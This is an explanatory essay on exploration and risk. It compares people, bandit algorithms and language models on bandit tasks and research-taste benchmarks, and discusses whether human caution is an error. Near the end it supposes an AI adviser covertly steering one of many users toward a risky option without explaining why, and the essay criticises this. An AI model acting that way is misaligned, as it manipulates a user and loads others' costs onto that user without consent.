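People usually picked the table they were less sure about. Their uncertainty predicted their choices better than the number of cards they had seen at each table did. It also did better overall than a calculation of how much the next card would teach them, though that calculation fitted 58 of the 194 people better. But when people knew very little about both tables, they preferred the one they knew better. This happened on about 22% of trials. Noise alone can't explain this preference, because it would pull choices towards 50–50, not towards the familiar table.

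Returning to a familiar table also let people decide faster, which fits Abir and colleagues' view that the reversal saves effort. A UCB rule with one fixed φ can't reproduce the reversal, because it would favor the less familiar option just as strongly at any level of overall uncertainty.

People who avoided uncertainty when they knew little did slightly better on the tests overall, but they also sought it most at other times. At a reviewer's suggestion, Abir and colleagues separated the two tendencies and found that the avoidance itself was associated with slightly lower test scores. Any harm from avoiding uncertainty therefore seems small, and good learners may accept it in return for less effort.

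People also differ in whether they seek or avoid uncertainty. Paunov, L’Hôtellier and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, studied 56 people choosing between two options whose payoffs jumped between three levels without warning. As in the Horizon Task, the researchers dictated some of the choices. Some participants sought uncertainty and others avoided it, and these differences were stable between testing days. These opposite effects could nearly cancel out in a group average, even though uncertainty affected nearly everyone. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether people explore in a directed way.

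Uncertainty also made participants rely more on two habits. They tended to repeat their last choice, and to stay after a good result and switch after a bad one. These habits can be mistaken for an attitude to uncertainty. For example, someone who switches after one bad payoff may appear to be exploring when they are only reacting to the loss. Paunov and colleagues included the habits in their model and still found that people differed in how they responded to uncertainty.

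### Distraction by randomness

Another limitation of bandit tasks is that trying an option takes only one choice. In many real searches, such as looking for a job in an unfamiliar city, a person takes many steps before finding out whether any of them helped. RL agents face the same problem when rewards are rare, so their designers often add an internal reward, sometimes called curiosity, for discovering things along the way.

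An agent that gets an internal reward for unexpected images may stop exploring and keep watching a television that shows random static, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. Three common internal rewards differ in how long they keep the agent watching.

| Internal reward | What earns it | Attraction to pure randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Reaching situations the agent has rarely visited | Persists |
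| Surprise | Seeing results the agent did not expect | Persists |
| Information gain | Seeing something that changes the agent's beliefs about how its surroundings work | Fades once there is nothing left to learn |

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people make the same mistake. Participants moved between 61 pictures by clicking on one of three disks below each picture. A chain of six pictures led to a goal, and wrong clicks could lead to two trap pictures near the start. At the fourth picture, one disk led to the equivalent of the television, which was a random one of 50 further pictures, none with a reward. From there, one disk always led back and the other two led to another random picture.

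Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers had made two of them almost impossible to reach, so each person kept finding the same one. That goal was worth 2 francs for some of the 57 people in the analysis and 3 or 4 for others. Someone who had found only 2 francs had a good reason to keep looking, unlike someone who had found 4.

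As expected, people who had found the 2-franc goal searched longest and spent the most time among the random pictures. Their searches did not get shorter between the second and fifth rounds, although by then they could have worked out that this area led nowhere. Some people who had found the best goal also went back to this area. They had not simply lost their way, since 30 of the 57 could later draw the complete route to the goal.

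Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four RL models to people's clicks, one for each internal reward and one without any. The novelty-seeking model described people best, followed by the one based on information gain. By the fifth round, the novelty model predicted over 60% of clicks, compared with 33% by chance. With 50 pictures appearing at random, each one stays fairly rare, so a person drawn to rare pictures has a reason to keep returning.

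People therefore behaved like curiosity-driven agents, specifically a kind that is prone to distraction. But Modirshanechi and colleagues regard the models, which had about 30 adjustable parameters, as summaries of what people did, not as proof of how they thought. Participants also lost only time by making extra clicks, and might have given up on the random pictures sooner if each click had cost money.

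### Do algorithms explore better?

The case for algorithms rests partly on mathematical guarantees. Auer and colleagues proved in 2002 that the regret of one UCB rule grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds, provided that payoffs have known limits and each option's average never changes. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million therefore only doubles the main term of this bound. Neither people nor ε-greedy rules with a fixed ε have such a guarantee.

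The guarantee means little over short horizons, however. For two options that pay between 0 and 1 and have averages 0.1 apart, the theorem limits expected regret after 1,000 rounds to about 553, but choosing the worse option every time would give a regret of only 100. The limit stays above the regret from always choosing the worse option until about 7,100 rounds. UCB rules usually do much better than the limit, but the theorem is no reason to prefer them to a sensible person in a task of ten or twenty choices. If the task is very small and its rules are known, a computer can instead calculate the best strategy exactly, as Wilson and colleagues did for the Horizon Task.

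An algorithm should have its clearest advantage over people in long tasks with many options and stable payoffs. It keeps an exact record of every option and can calculate all the scores in far less time than the 0.4-second limit that made Wu and colleagues' participants explore less. People forget what they have seen, repeat choices out of habit and choose more randomly than the best strategy would. In simulations by Tomov and colleagues, the formula that combined both kinds of exploration earned more than versions with only one, and people who relied more on each kind also did better. Software that applied the formula consistently could avoid some of the mistakes people make.

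But many options help an algorithm only if it has enough tries. Auer and colleagues' rule starts by trying every option once. On a grid with more tiles than clicks, it would run out of clicks before it used anything it had learned. Innovations Report's *How Humans and Machines Navigate Complex Situations* describes a 2018 experiment with such grids, in which 241 people discovered that neighbouring tiles had similar values and used this to guess where good ones might be. The model that best predicted their choices combined an algorithm that generalizes from known tiles to their neighbours with one that favours unfamiliar tiles. Like people, an algorithm needs to be able to generalize, and its designer has to build in that ability or let the algorithm learn it.

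The guarantee also depends on average payoffs staying fixed over time. A rule that assumes fixed averages becomes more certain about an option even if its information about that option is old. The Kalman filter can correct for this by adding some uncertainty to every option in each round. If the true averages in the box example drifted with a standard deviation of 2 per round, the error for box A would grow from 3.0 to 7.0 after ten rounds without a try. Box A would then be about as uncertain as box B was after its single try. The correction works well only if the designer has a reasonable idea of how fast payoffs change.

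People's strategies also depend on whether payoffs change. Ferguson, Fyshe and colleagues (2023) found this in *Humans Adopt Different Exploration Strategies Depending on the Environment* by giving the same 30 people one bandit with stable payoffs and one with shifting payoffs. Adapting doesn't guarantee good results, though. Witte and colleagues' participants lost reward with four drifting arms.

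In Paunov and colleagues' task, where payoffs changed, choosing at random earned 49.5 points per choice, participants averaged 54.0, and a simulated learner that knew how the payoffs worked earned 55.1. Participants achieved about 80% of the learner's improvement over chance. The learner was the best within only one family of strategies. Paunov and colleagues note that for most natural problems, which have noisy, changing payoffs and no fixed end, no known or practical strategy guarantees the highest long-term reward.

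The simulated learner also started with information that people usually have to work out, such as the possible payoff levels. Outside the laboratory, people can be the ones who start with more knowledge. Fox and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned a computer game much faster than RL algorithms because they already knew that ladders are for climbing and that demons are dangerous. When the researchers redrew the game so that these objects were unrecognizable, people learned much more slowly, while the algorithms did as well as before.

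## How language models explore compared with people

Language models that answer without reasoning first tend to explore poorly in bandit tasks. Some settle on one option too early, and others switch without regard to what they could learn. Models that reason first explore much more like people. Most of this evidence comes from small tasks and from models released in 2025 or earlier. In open-ended AI research, a 2026 model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts.

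### People, models and algorithms on the same tasks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave language models two bandit tasks that people had already played. Gershman's two-armed task, with data from 45 people, had ten-round games in which each arm's average reward stayed fixed. The other task, which 31 people had played in a laboratory, had four arms whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds.

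Three of the models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, normally answer directly. The researchers classed the other three, o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, as reasoning models. All six are now old. The researchers fitted the same choice model to every player. It includes an uncertainty bonus, φ, which is negative for players who avoid unfamiliar arms.

| Player | Bonus, two arms | Regret, two arms | Bonus, four arms | Regret, four arms |
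|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.08 | 11.3 | 0.88 | 1,509 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.26 | 13.5 | −7.98 | 3,599 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.56 | 10.7 | −5.42 | 3,248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 | 10.9 | −4.42 | 3,089 |
| o3-mini | 2.56 | 14.1 | −4.19 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.67 | 15.7 | −2.76 | 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.61 | 14.0 | −2.46 | 1,532 |
| UCB algorithm | 1.40 | 14.7 | −9.98 | 2,308 |

In the two-armed bandit task, the models that answered directly showed no directed exploration, while all three reasoning models had larger exploration bonuses than people. Under a second formula, Gemini 1.5 Flash was almost level with people, and the other two reasoning models were above them.

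This extra exploration didn't improve results. The two arms' averages differed by about 11.3 points in a typical game, so a player who tried each arm once would lose about that much by choosing the worse one. People's total regret was no higher than that. The reasoning models lost about 3 to 4 points more, and two of the models that answered directly did as well as people while showing no sign of directed exploration. A ten-round game with fixed averages is too easy to show whether a player explores well.

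Performance differed more clearly on the drifting task. People lost about 5 points per round compared with the best available choice, and GPT-4o mini lost about 12. Reasoning roughly halved the models' regret, meaning the points lost this way. Even asking DeepSeek-V3 to think out loud reduced its regret from 3,089 to 1,678. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, people nearly tied with Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, with differences well within the margin of error, although the paper says people had the lowest regret.

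Every model had a negative uncertainty bonus in this task, which the researchers interpret as a failure to explore effectively. But the UCB algorithm also scored negative, even though its formula always adds a bonus for uncertainty. This is probably because the fitted choice model allows the arms' averages to drift, while UCB assumes they are fixed. UCB therefore returns to neglected arms too rarely, which results in a negative fitted bonus.

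Like UCB, the language models may have wrongly assumed that rewards were fixed. Their instructions mentioned "uncertain rewards over time" but did not say that the averages would change. Both the models and UCB favoured the best-looking arm most strongly around round 50 and adjusted later, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to assuming fixed rewards. The negative bonuses therefore show that the models rechecked arms too rarely, but not that they disliked uncertainty. The human figure also depends heavily on the choice model. It falls from 0.88 to 0.16, about one standard error from zero, when the model leaves out people's habit of repeating their last choice.

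People also differed from one another much more than repeated runs of a model did. In the drifting task, the estimated standard deviation of the bonus was 0.85 among people and between 0.11 and 0.31 among runs of the same model.

### Gathering evidence and using it

A player can do badly on a bandit task by trying the wrong options or by drawing the wrong conclusions from the results. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a task that separates these two errors. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in any round, and then names the biased one. The presses earn nothing and serve only to gather evidence.

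The best strategy is to press whichever available button is most likely to be the biased one. Suppose a player has two presses and the first, on button A, shows red, which raises the chance that A is biased from 25% to 37.5%. If the player presses A again and then names the most likely button, they will be right 44% of the time. If they press a different button instead, they will be right only 37.5% of the time, because neither result would give them a reason to prefer another button to A.

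The researchers calculated how often each player would have been right if they had drawn the best possible conclusion from their own presses. The sampling loss is the gap between that rate and the optimum. The inference loss is the gap between that rate and how often the player was actually right, and it comes from misusing the evidence.

A perfect player would succeed in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the study succeeded in about 61%, losing 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference. Eight language models with extended reasoning lost more through sampling (5.1 points on average) than through inference (2.9). The best model, GPT-5 mini, was about as successful overall as people.

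Extended reasoning cut inference loss by 10.9 points compared with the same models at low reasoning effort, but it cut sampling loss by only 3.0. Every model sampled worse than people, although the difference was not statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, which lost 2.8 points. GPT-5 lost 6.4 points, more than the 4.1 lost by the smaller GPT-5 mini.

The sampling gap doesn't seem to come from too little reasoning. The model gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning in sampling rounds, but only 2,000 to 5,000 before its final answer. Training on human choices didn't close the gap either. The Centaur models, Llama models trained on data from psychology experiments, performed close to chance.

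The different interfaces could explain some of the gap. People used a screen that blocked unavailable buttons, while models typed a letter and sometimes chose an unavailable button. But when Guiomar and colleagues excluded games with such errors, reasoning still helped inference much more than it helped sampling.

Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 spread its presses too widely because it chose buttons almost independently of the evidence, so these results do not simply mean that models explore too little. Always pressing the least familiar button would also work badly in this task. People were better at choosing presses that would help them decide, which here usually meant returning to a promising button. The researchers tested only one combination of buttons and odds, and they note that other settings may call for different strategies.

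### Sticking with an early choice

Models that must answer immediately can be extremely repetitive. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 chose between two planets, X and Y, in search of gold. Each model completed 200 runs of 100 trials per condition, answering with a single token each time.

When both planets paid off 25% of the time, the models almost always started with planet X. At the least random setting, 90% to 97% of runs then had the model choosing the same planet at least 80% of the time. After finding nothing, the models switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time. People in an earlier experiment split their choices almost evenly on average, and the standard deviation of 18 percentage points suggests that few favoured one planet so strongly.

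Averages across runs can hide this behaviour. At one setting, DeepSeek chose each planet about half the time overall, but within a single run it typically stayed with one planet. A single conversation with such a model would therefore look very different from the average.

However, the experiment didn't show that this rigidity hurts performance. When both planets were equally good, every pattern of choices yielded the same amount of gold on average. In the other condition, X yielded gold 75% of the time and Y 25%, so the models' habit of starting with X helped them. They typically found gold about 73 or 74 times, compared with an expected 75 for always choosing X. A fairer test would sometimes make Y the better planet.

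The models also had no chance to reason, and reasoning greatly changed behaviour in the two studies above. Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices and concluded that these systems learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. But they capped the measure of determinism at 5, and nearly every estimate reached that cap. The result supports the claim that choices were highly consistent, but can't show how consistent they were.

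Raising a model's temperature setting makes its choice of each token more random. At the highest temperature, Gemini 2.5 switched much more often but performed worse, choosing the better planet only 65% of the time and finding gold about 50 times. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid answers, but these made up only about 2% of responses, so they can explain very little of it.

Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) explain in *DORA Explorer* why random wording is a poor substitute for exploration. A higher temperature might change how a model phrases an action without changing the action, or it might produce an instruction that the game can't use. They tested Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, on a bandit task with 500 rounds. In 90% of runs at a temperature of 0.7, the model never chose the best arm after round 250.

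Raising the temperature to 1.5 helped. The model did not abandon the best arm in any run, and it chose that arm 67.5% of the time, compared with 82% for UCB. Randomness in the output can therefore get a stuck model to try other options, but it still makes the model choose other options after it has found a good one.

Gurjar and colleagues instead had models list several actions and choose among them less and less randomly over time. In text adventures, the method also removed actions the model had already tried in the same situation. This raised the score of another small model, Qwen-2.5 7B, from 31.4% to 45.5% in a cooking game.

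### How names and numbers steer exploration

A bandit algorithm doesn't use the names of its options, but those names may affect a language model's choices. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested this with three options that always paid 75, 50 and 25, so trying each one once was enough to find the best. The names were either random strings or words that suggested how good the options were. In one version, the researchers made the names misleading by swapping those of the best and worst options.

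The table shows regret when the options were called "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" and the task was described as a bandit problem. A regret of 0 means always choosing the best option, and 1 means always choosing the worst.

| Player | Random names | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
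| UCB algorithm | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random names, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did about as well as UCB. With helpful names, Qwen3-32B chose the best option immediately and had no regret, which no algorithm could match without reading the names. Because it relied on the names, it did very badly when they were misleading. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much less affected, except in a clothing recommendation task with misleading item descriptions, where its regret rose to 0.56.

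It's reasonable to start with an option called "Highest", but it's a mistake to keep choosing it and receiving 25 without ever checking the others. Austin and colleagues had no human participants, so their study doesn't show whether people would do better. People also rely on familiar cues, as the redrawn computer game showed.

Models usually explored more when the options paid −75, −50 and −25 instead, even though the differences between the options were the same. They may treat a positive number as good enough and a negative one as a reason to look elsewhere. In a separate test of single rewards, this effect was strong in Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite showed it only in the clothing task with descriptive names.

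Warning the models that names might be misleading usually lowered regret when the names were misleading, but raised it when they were helpful. A user who adds such a warning therefore needs some idea of how reliable the names are. Each main condition had only ten runs, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the small ones.

### How training can teach greed

Training a model on bandit tasks can improve its average results while making it more likely to give up on the best option. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models on games with five arms. One method rewarded the model each time it chose the same arm as the UCB algorithm. They then tested it on 64 games of 300 rounds each.

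The 7-billion-parameter model chose the best arm 63% of the time before training and 86% after, compared with 81% for UCB. But in six of the 64 games, the trained model never chose the best arm in the second half. This happened in three games for UCB and none for the untrained model. Those counts are small, so the comparison with UCB is weak evidence by itself.

The model's written reasoning supports the concern. In 98% of its explanations, it used a formula similar to UCB, but its bonus for an arm depended only on how many times the arm had been tried. UCB's bonus also grows slowly while an arm goes unused. For an arm tried twice, UCB's bonus in these tests would rise from 0.70 after 50 rounds to 0.84 after 300, while the model's would stay at 0.37. The model might therefore never go back to an arm that had started badly.

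Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned this because UCB rarely explores late in a game. By then, UCB nearly always chooses the arm with the best average, so a model that copies it can earn most of its reward by being greedy. A higher average reward doesn't show that training has taught a model to explore, since a few very poor games may barely lower the average.

### What bandits leave out

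Most real exploration requires more than choosing from a short list. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested several older models on bandits and on tasks that also involved movement and memory. On the bandits, models explored better when told to find out which arm was best than when told simply to pull the best arm. With the first instruction, GPT-4 did about as well as standard algorithms when the arms were clearly different. But when searching for a hidden reward on a five-by-five grid, the models often went back to squares they had already searched, even with detailed instructions.

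In Atari games, GPT-4o often recognized what it needed to do but could not do it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, it identified the key as a goal but scored zero because it couldn't time its movements. A low score in such a game is therefore weak evidence of whether the model chose a sensible place to explore. Sasso and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, so their results don't show what current models can do, but they do show which abilities a bandit task doesn't measure.

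Scientific research also requires exploration, because each experiment uses resources that could have gone to another. *TastyBench* uses the term "research taste" for skills such as designing experiments and interpreting their results, and argues that good taste lets a researcher learn more from less computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) measured research taste with *TasteVal*, a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them.

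On each task, Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts. If efficiency is proportional to progress per unit of computing power, the model would need about 43% as much computing power to make the same progress.

The result is strong evidence that a current model can choose useful experiments, but it doesn't isolate exploration. A researcher can be efficient by noticing what they don't know and testing it, or by starting with such good ideas that they need few tests. Language models are trained on a great deal of AI research, which should help them start with good ideas. Qwen3-32B had a similar advantage when the names of its options were helpful, and it got perfect results with almost no exploration. *TasteVal* measures how well knowledge and exploration work together, while a bandit task with random names removes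 most of the knowledge a model could use.

A different test of research judgement appears to favour people. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best model it tested, Claude Fable 5, reached 60% at maximum effort. But a discussion of the benchmark, *Taste: can AI models judge AI safety research proposals*, confirms that the human raters could talk to one another and revise their scores, while the models could not. Before the raters talked, their agreement was little better than chance.

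TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred research succeeds. A model could score poorly because it has bad judgement or because it disagrees with the experts for good reasons. *TasteVal* is more informative about exploration because it compares what people and models achieved with their experiments.

### Whether newer models still explore too little

The bandit studies and *TasteVal* tested different generations of models. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that pace was steady, the best models were about a quarter as efficient as the experts in December 2025 and overtook them around the middle of 2026. Zhang and colleagues and Guiomar and colleagues compared people with models from before this improvement, so even if their results are correct, they may be weak evidence about Opus 5.5.

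Language models do not always under-explore. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched UCB when the options had random names, and reasoning greatly reduced regret even in models from early 2025. Under-exploration is best documented in small models and in models that have to answer immediately. A newer model may still under-explore if a product limits its reasoning to make it faster or cheaper.

Even a model that explores enough overall might still rely too much on a familiar name, fail to recheck an option whose value has changed, or choose tests that don't help it decide. Better general reasoning doesn't necessarily fix these problems. In Guiomar and colleagues' task, for example, sampling improved only slightly with better reasoning.

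No study here compares people with the newest models on a bandit task, so it's unclear how much of the gap remains. A useful test would give people and models the same options with drifting rewards, the same information about the drift, and equal time to think. The options would have random names, and the position of the best one would change. Repeating the test with informative names would then show how much of a model's success comes from prior knowledge and how much from exploration.

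## Whether human caution is a mistake or a preference

The argument for risk-neutral advice has three premises:

1. Risk-averse people give up expected value.
2. Giving up expected value is an error.
3. Advice should correct errors.

Risk-averse people are, by definition, willing to give up some expected value to reduce risk, and experiments show that many people are risk averse about likely gains. The main dispute is over whether giving up expected value is an error. If it is, an adviser should recommend whatever pays most on average, regardless of the user's own attitude to risk.

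Some AI researchers assume that human caution is a mistake. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) treats the patterns in prospect theory as misperceptions to correct. In one of its examples, people pay a premium of 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the average loss is only 10. But losing 1,000 might leave somebody unable to pay the rent, while paying 15 would not. Expected utility theory allows for this, because money can be worth more to people when they have less of it. A more defensible claim is that caution is an error when the changing value of money can't explain it.

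### What the value of money can explain

The economist Matthew Rabin proved that the falling value of an extra dollar as people get richer explains almost none of their caution about modest sums. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) illustrates the theorem with pairs of bets. Someone who would refuse the first bet in a pair at every level of wealth, only because extra dollars are worth less to them as they get richer, must also refuse the second.

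| Refuses an even chance of | Must also refuse an even chance of |
|---|---|
| Losing $100 or winning $101 | Losing $10,000 or winning any amount |
| Losing $100 or winning $110 | Losing $1,000 or winning any amount |
| Losing $1,000 or winning $1,050 | Losing $20,000 or winning any amount |
| Losing $10,000 or winning $12,500 | Losing $60,000 or winning any amount |

To see why, suppose somebody always refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11. Let the last ten dollars they own be worth 1 unit each on average. The refusal implies that the next $11 are worth at most 10/11 of a unit each. The person would still refuse the bet if they were $11 richer, so the following $11 are worth at most (10/11)² each, and so on. By the time they are $880 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most about 1/2,000 of a unit.

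All possible winnings together are therefore worth at most 11 × (10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 110 units. Each dollar is also worth more to the person as they get poorer, so losing $100 takes away at least 120 units of value. They would have to refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $1 billion.

The theorem holds even if people refuse the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. Someone who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever they have less than $350,000 would, with $340,000, also have to refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

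Caution about large sums is much easier to justify. *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?* (Choukhmane and de Silva, 2024) estimated a risk-aversion parameter of 2.5 from American workplace retirement accounts. At that value, someone with $100,000 would pay about $1,250 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $10,000, but only about 12 cents to avoid the same gamble over $100.

Rabin's theorem rules out the standard justification for refusing small bets, but it doesn't prove that refusing them is a mistake. Rabin attributes these refusals to loss aversion and to a habit of judging each risk separately.

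### One bet or a hundred

Judging risks separately can be an error by a person's own standards. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200 but was willing to take 100 such bets. Each bet gains $50 on average, so 100 bets gain an average of $5,000. The player loses money overall only by winning 33 or fewer of them. If the bets are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 2,300, and the chance of losing more than $1,000 is about 1 in 62,000.

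As Rabin points out, people might refuse one such bet on each of 100 days but accept all 100 if offered them together. They would then give up $5,000 on average by making a series of refusals they wouldn't choose as a whole. An adviser who points this out isn't imposing a different attitude to risk. Somebody who insures every phone and kettle may be making the same mistake.

The argument holds only if the person can withstand a run of losses, further bets are available, and the results are largely independent. It applies to a series of bets, so it doesn't show that someone should accept a bet they will face only once.

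### Caution that people would defend

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that caution can be rational even when the value of money doesn't explain it. In her risk-weighted theory, people can know the odds perfectly well but give extra weight to the worse outcomes. For an option with two possible outcomes, the formula is:

Value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and both outcomes are measured by how much the person values them. The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral person has r(p) = p, and a cautious person might have r(p) = p². For an even chance of 0 or 3, the cautious person's value is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so they prefer a sure 1. They prefer it because they care more about what they can be sure of getting, not because they underestimate the chance of winning.

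The theory also allows a well-known pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer option A to B and option D to C:

| Option | Possible results |
|---|---|
| A | $1 million for certain |
| B | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| C | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing |
| D | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

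Switching from A to B gives up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, and so does switching from C to D. Under expected utility theory, a person should therefore make both switches or neither. Suppose somebody has the risk function r(p) = p² and values $5 million twice as much as $1 million. The four options are then worth 1, 0.990, 0.012 and 0.020, so this person prefers A to B and D to C.

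Experimenters can test whether people regard such choices as mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which principles of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then showed them where their lottery choices broke those principles. Many revised their choices to follow them. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) ran a similar study with 596 Cornell students, using hypothetical retirement investments. After reconsidering, the students were more consistent with all the principles of expected utility theory except one related to regret.

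These results suggest that some risky choices are mistakes by people's own standards. But someone can follow every principle of expected utility theory and still be very cautious with large sums, so being consistent doesn't require being risk neutral. The researchers' explanations may also have influenced the revisions. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both this method and a more direct alternative as involving some education or "preaching".

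Some apparent caution is inertia, rather than a mistake about risk or a preference for safety. Choukhmane and de Silva studied how workers responded when employers put their retirement savings into different default funds. They estimate that 94% of investors would want to hold shares if doing so took no effort, and that changing a portfolio feels like a cost of about $160. A worker who leaves their savings in a safe fund may not have got round to moving them. An adviser who took this for risk aversion would keep recommending a fund the worker never chose.

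### When gains and losses multiply

Repeating a bet can also be a reason for caution. Collins's *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics* discusses a coin-flip bet that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% per flip. But a player who starts with $100 and gets one heads and one tails ends with $100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = $90, a loss of about 5% per flip.

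After 100 flips, players have about $13,150 on average, but a typical player, who gets 50 heads and 50 tails, has 52 cents. The average is so high because a few players get extremely lucky. About 86% of players end up with less than they started with.

Samuelson's bets had fixed stakes, so wins and losses added up. Here the stakes change with the player's wealth, and each loss leaves less money to grow. Peters and Gell-Mann, in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), show that expected value is a good guide to long-run results when gains and losses add up. They also point out that it's unrealistic to assume possible gains never depend on current wealth. When results multiply, the growth rate of a single player's wealth is a better guide to what happens to most players.

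A player can also bet only part of their wealth. Betting a quarter of it each time turns the typical loss of 5% per flip into a gain of about 0.6%. Good advice might therefore be to accept the bet at a smaller size.

Growth is only one possible goal. Somebody who will play once, or who shares winnings with a large group, could reasonably care more about the average payoff. Under expected utility theory, the growth-maximizing choice is also best for people who value each doubling of their wealth equally, so compounding doesn't require a new theory of rational choice. But an adviser needs to know whether gains and losses will compound before calling it an error to refuse a bet.

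People may adjust to this difference without being told about it. In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) tested 58 people in Copenhagen who had no training in finance or mathematics. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Each participant completed two sessions, starting with 1,000 points. In one session, each of nine abstract images added or removed a fixed number of points. In the other, each image multiplied the total by a fixed factor, such as 1.184 or 0.649.

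Participants learned the effects by watching their points change. They then made 160 choices per session between pairs of images, and a coin flip decided which image in the chosen pair took effect. Their final points determined a bonus that averaged about $75.

The researchers estimated a risk-aversion parameter for each session. Somebody at 0 would value an even chance of having 500 or 2,000 points at 1,250 points, the average. Somebody at 1 would value it at 1,000 points, because halving and doubling cancel out. A value of 0 gives the fastest long-run growth when results add up, and a value of 1 does when they multiply. The group estimate was 0.10 when results added up and 1.06 when they multiplied, and all 58 participants had a higher estimate when results multiplied.

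That unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statistical model pulled individual estimates towards the group's. Much of the shift could also come from a simpler habit of ranking the images from worst to best and adding up the ranks. Someone who did this would look almost risk neutral in the session where the images were spaced fairly evenly by points, and close to growth-maximizing in the session where they were spaced fairly evenly by proportional change.

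Earlier evidence was mixed. An experiment with 18 people found a similar shift, but *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen et al., 2022) found it only among people who had to decide quickly. In the new experiment, people who were more cautious in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other (a correlation of 0.44). A person's score from one kind of bet may therefore show whether they are more cautious than others, but not how cautious they would be when results compound.

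### When too little exploration is an error

Refusing to explore can also be a mistake or a reasonable choice. In the earlier example, the choice was between a sure 7 each round and a box that was equally likely to pay 12 every round or 0 every round. Opening the box was worthwhile over ten rounds but not over one. Someone who refuses to open it because they haven't considered the later rounds is making an error that an adviser can explain.

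Someone close to retirement who decides against retraining may be right, because they may have too few working years left to recover the cost. An adviser needs to know how long the person will be able to use what they learn.

Other people may also get most of the benefit of exploring. Suppose 1,000 people each choose once, all their boxes are of the same type, and everyone sees what the first person gets. If the first person opens the box, they lose 1 on average compared with taking the sure 7. The other 999 then know which option is better and gain 2.5 each on average, almost 2,500 in total. The first farmer in a district to try a new crop may be in a similar position.

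The group would benefit if somebody opened the box, but a person who declines to go first isn't making a mistake. The others could offer compensation, which would have to be more than 1 for a risk-averse person. An adviser that serves all 1,000 people could instead steer one of them towards the box without explaining why. The adviser would then be treating a fair refusal as an error and putting the burden of getting information for everybody else on one user.

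### Whose attitude the advice should carry

The interests of one user and a group can also conflict over risk. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whether an AI system that makes decisions should act for its user or for the designers and regulators who control many such systems. She gives the example of a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first accident. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody.

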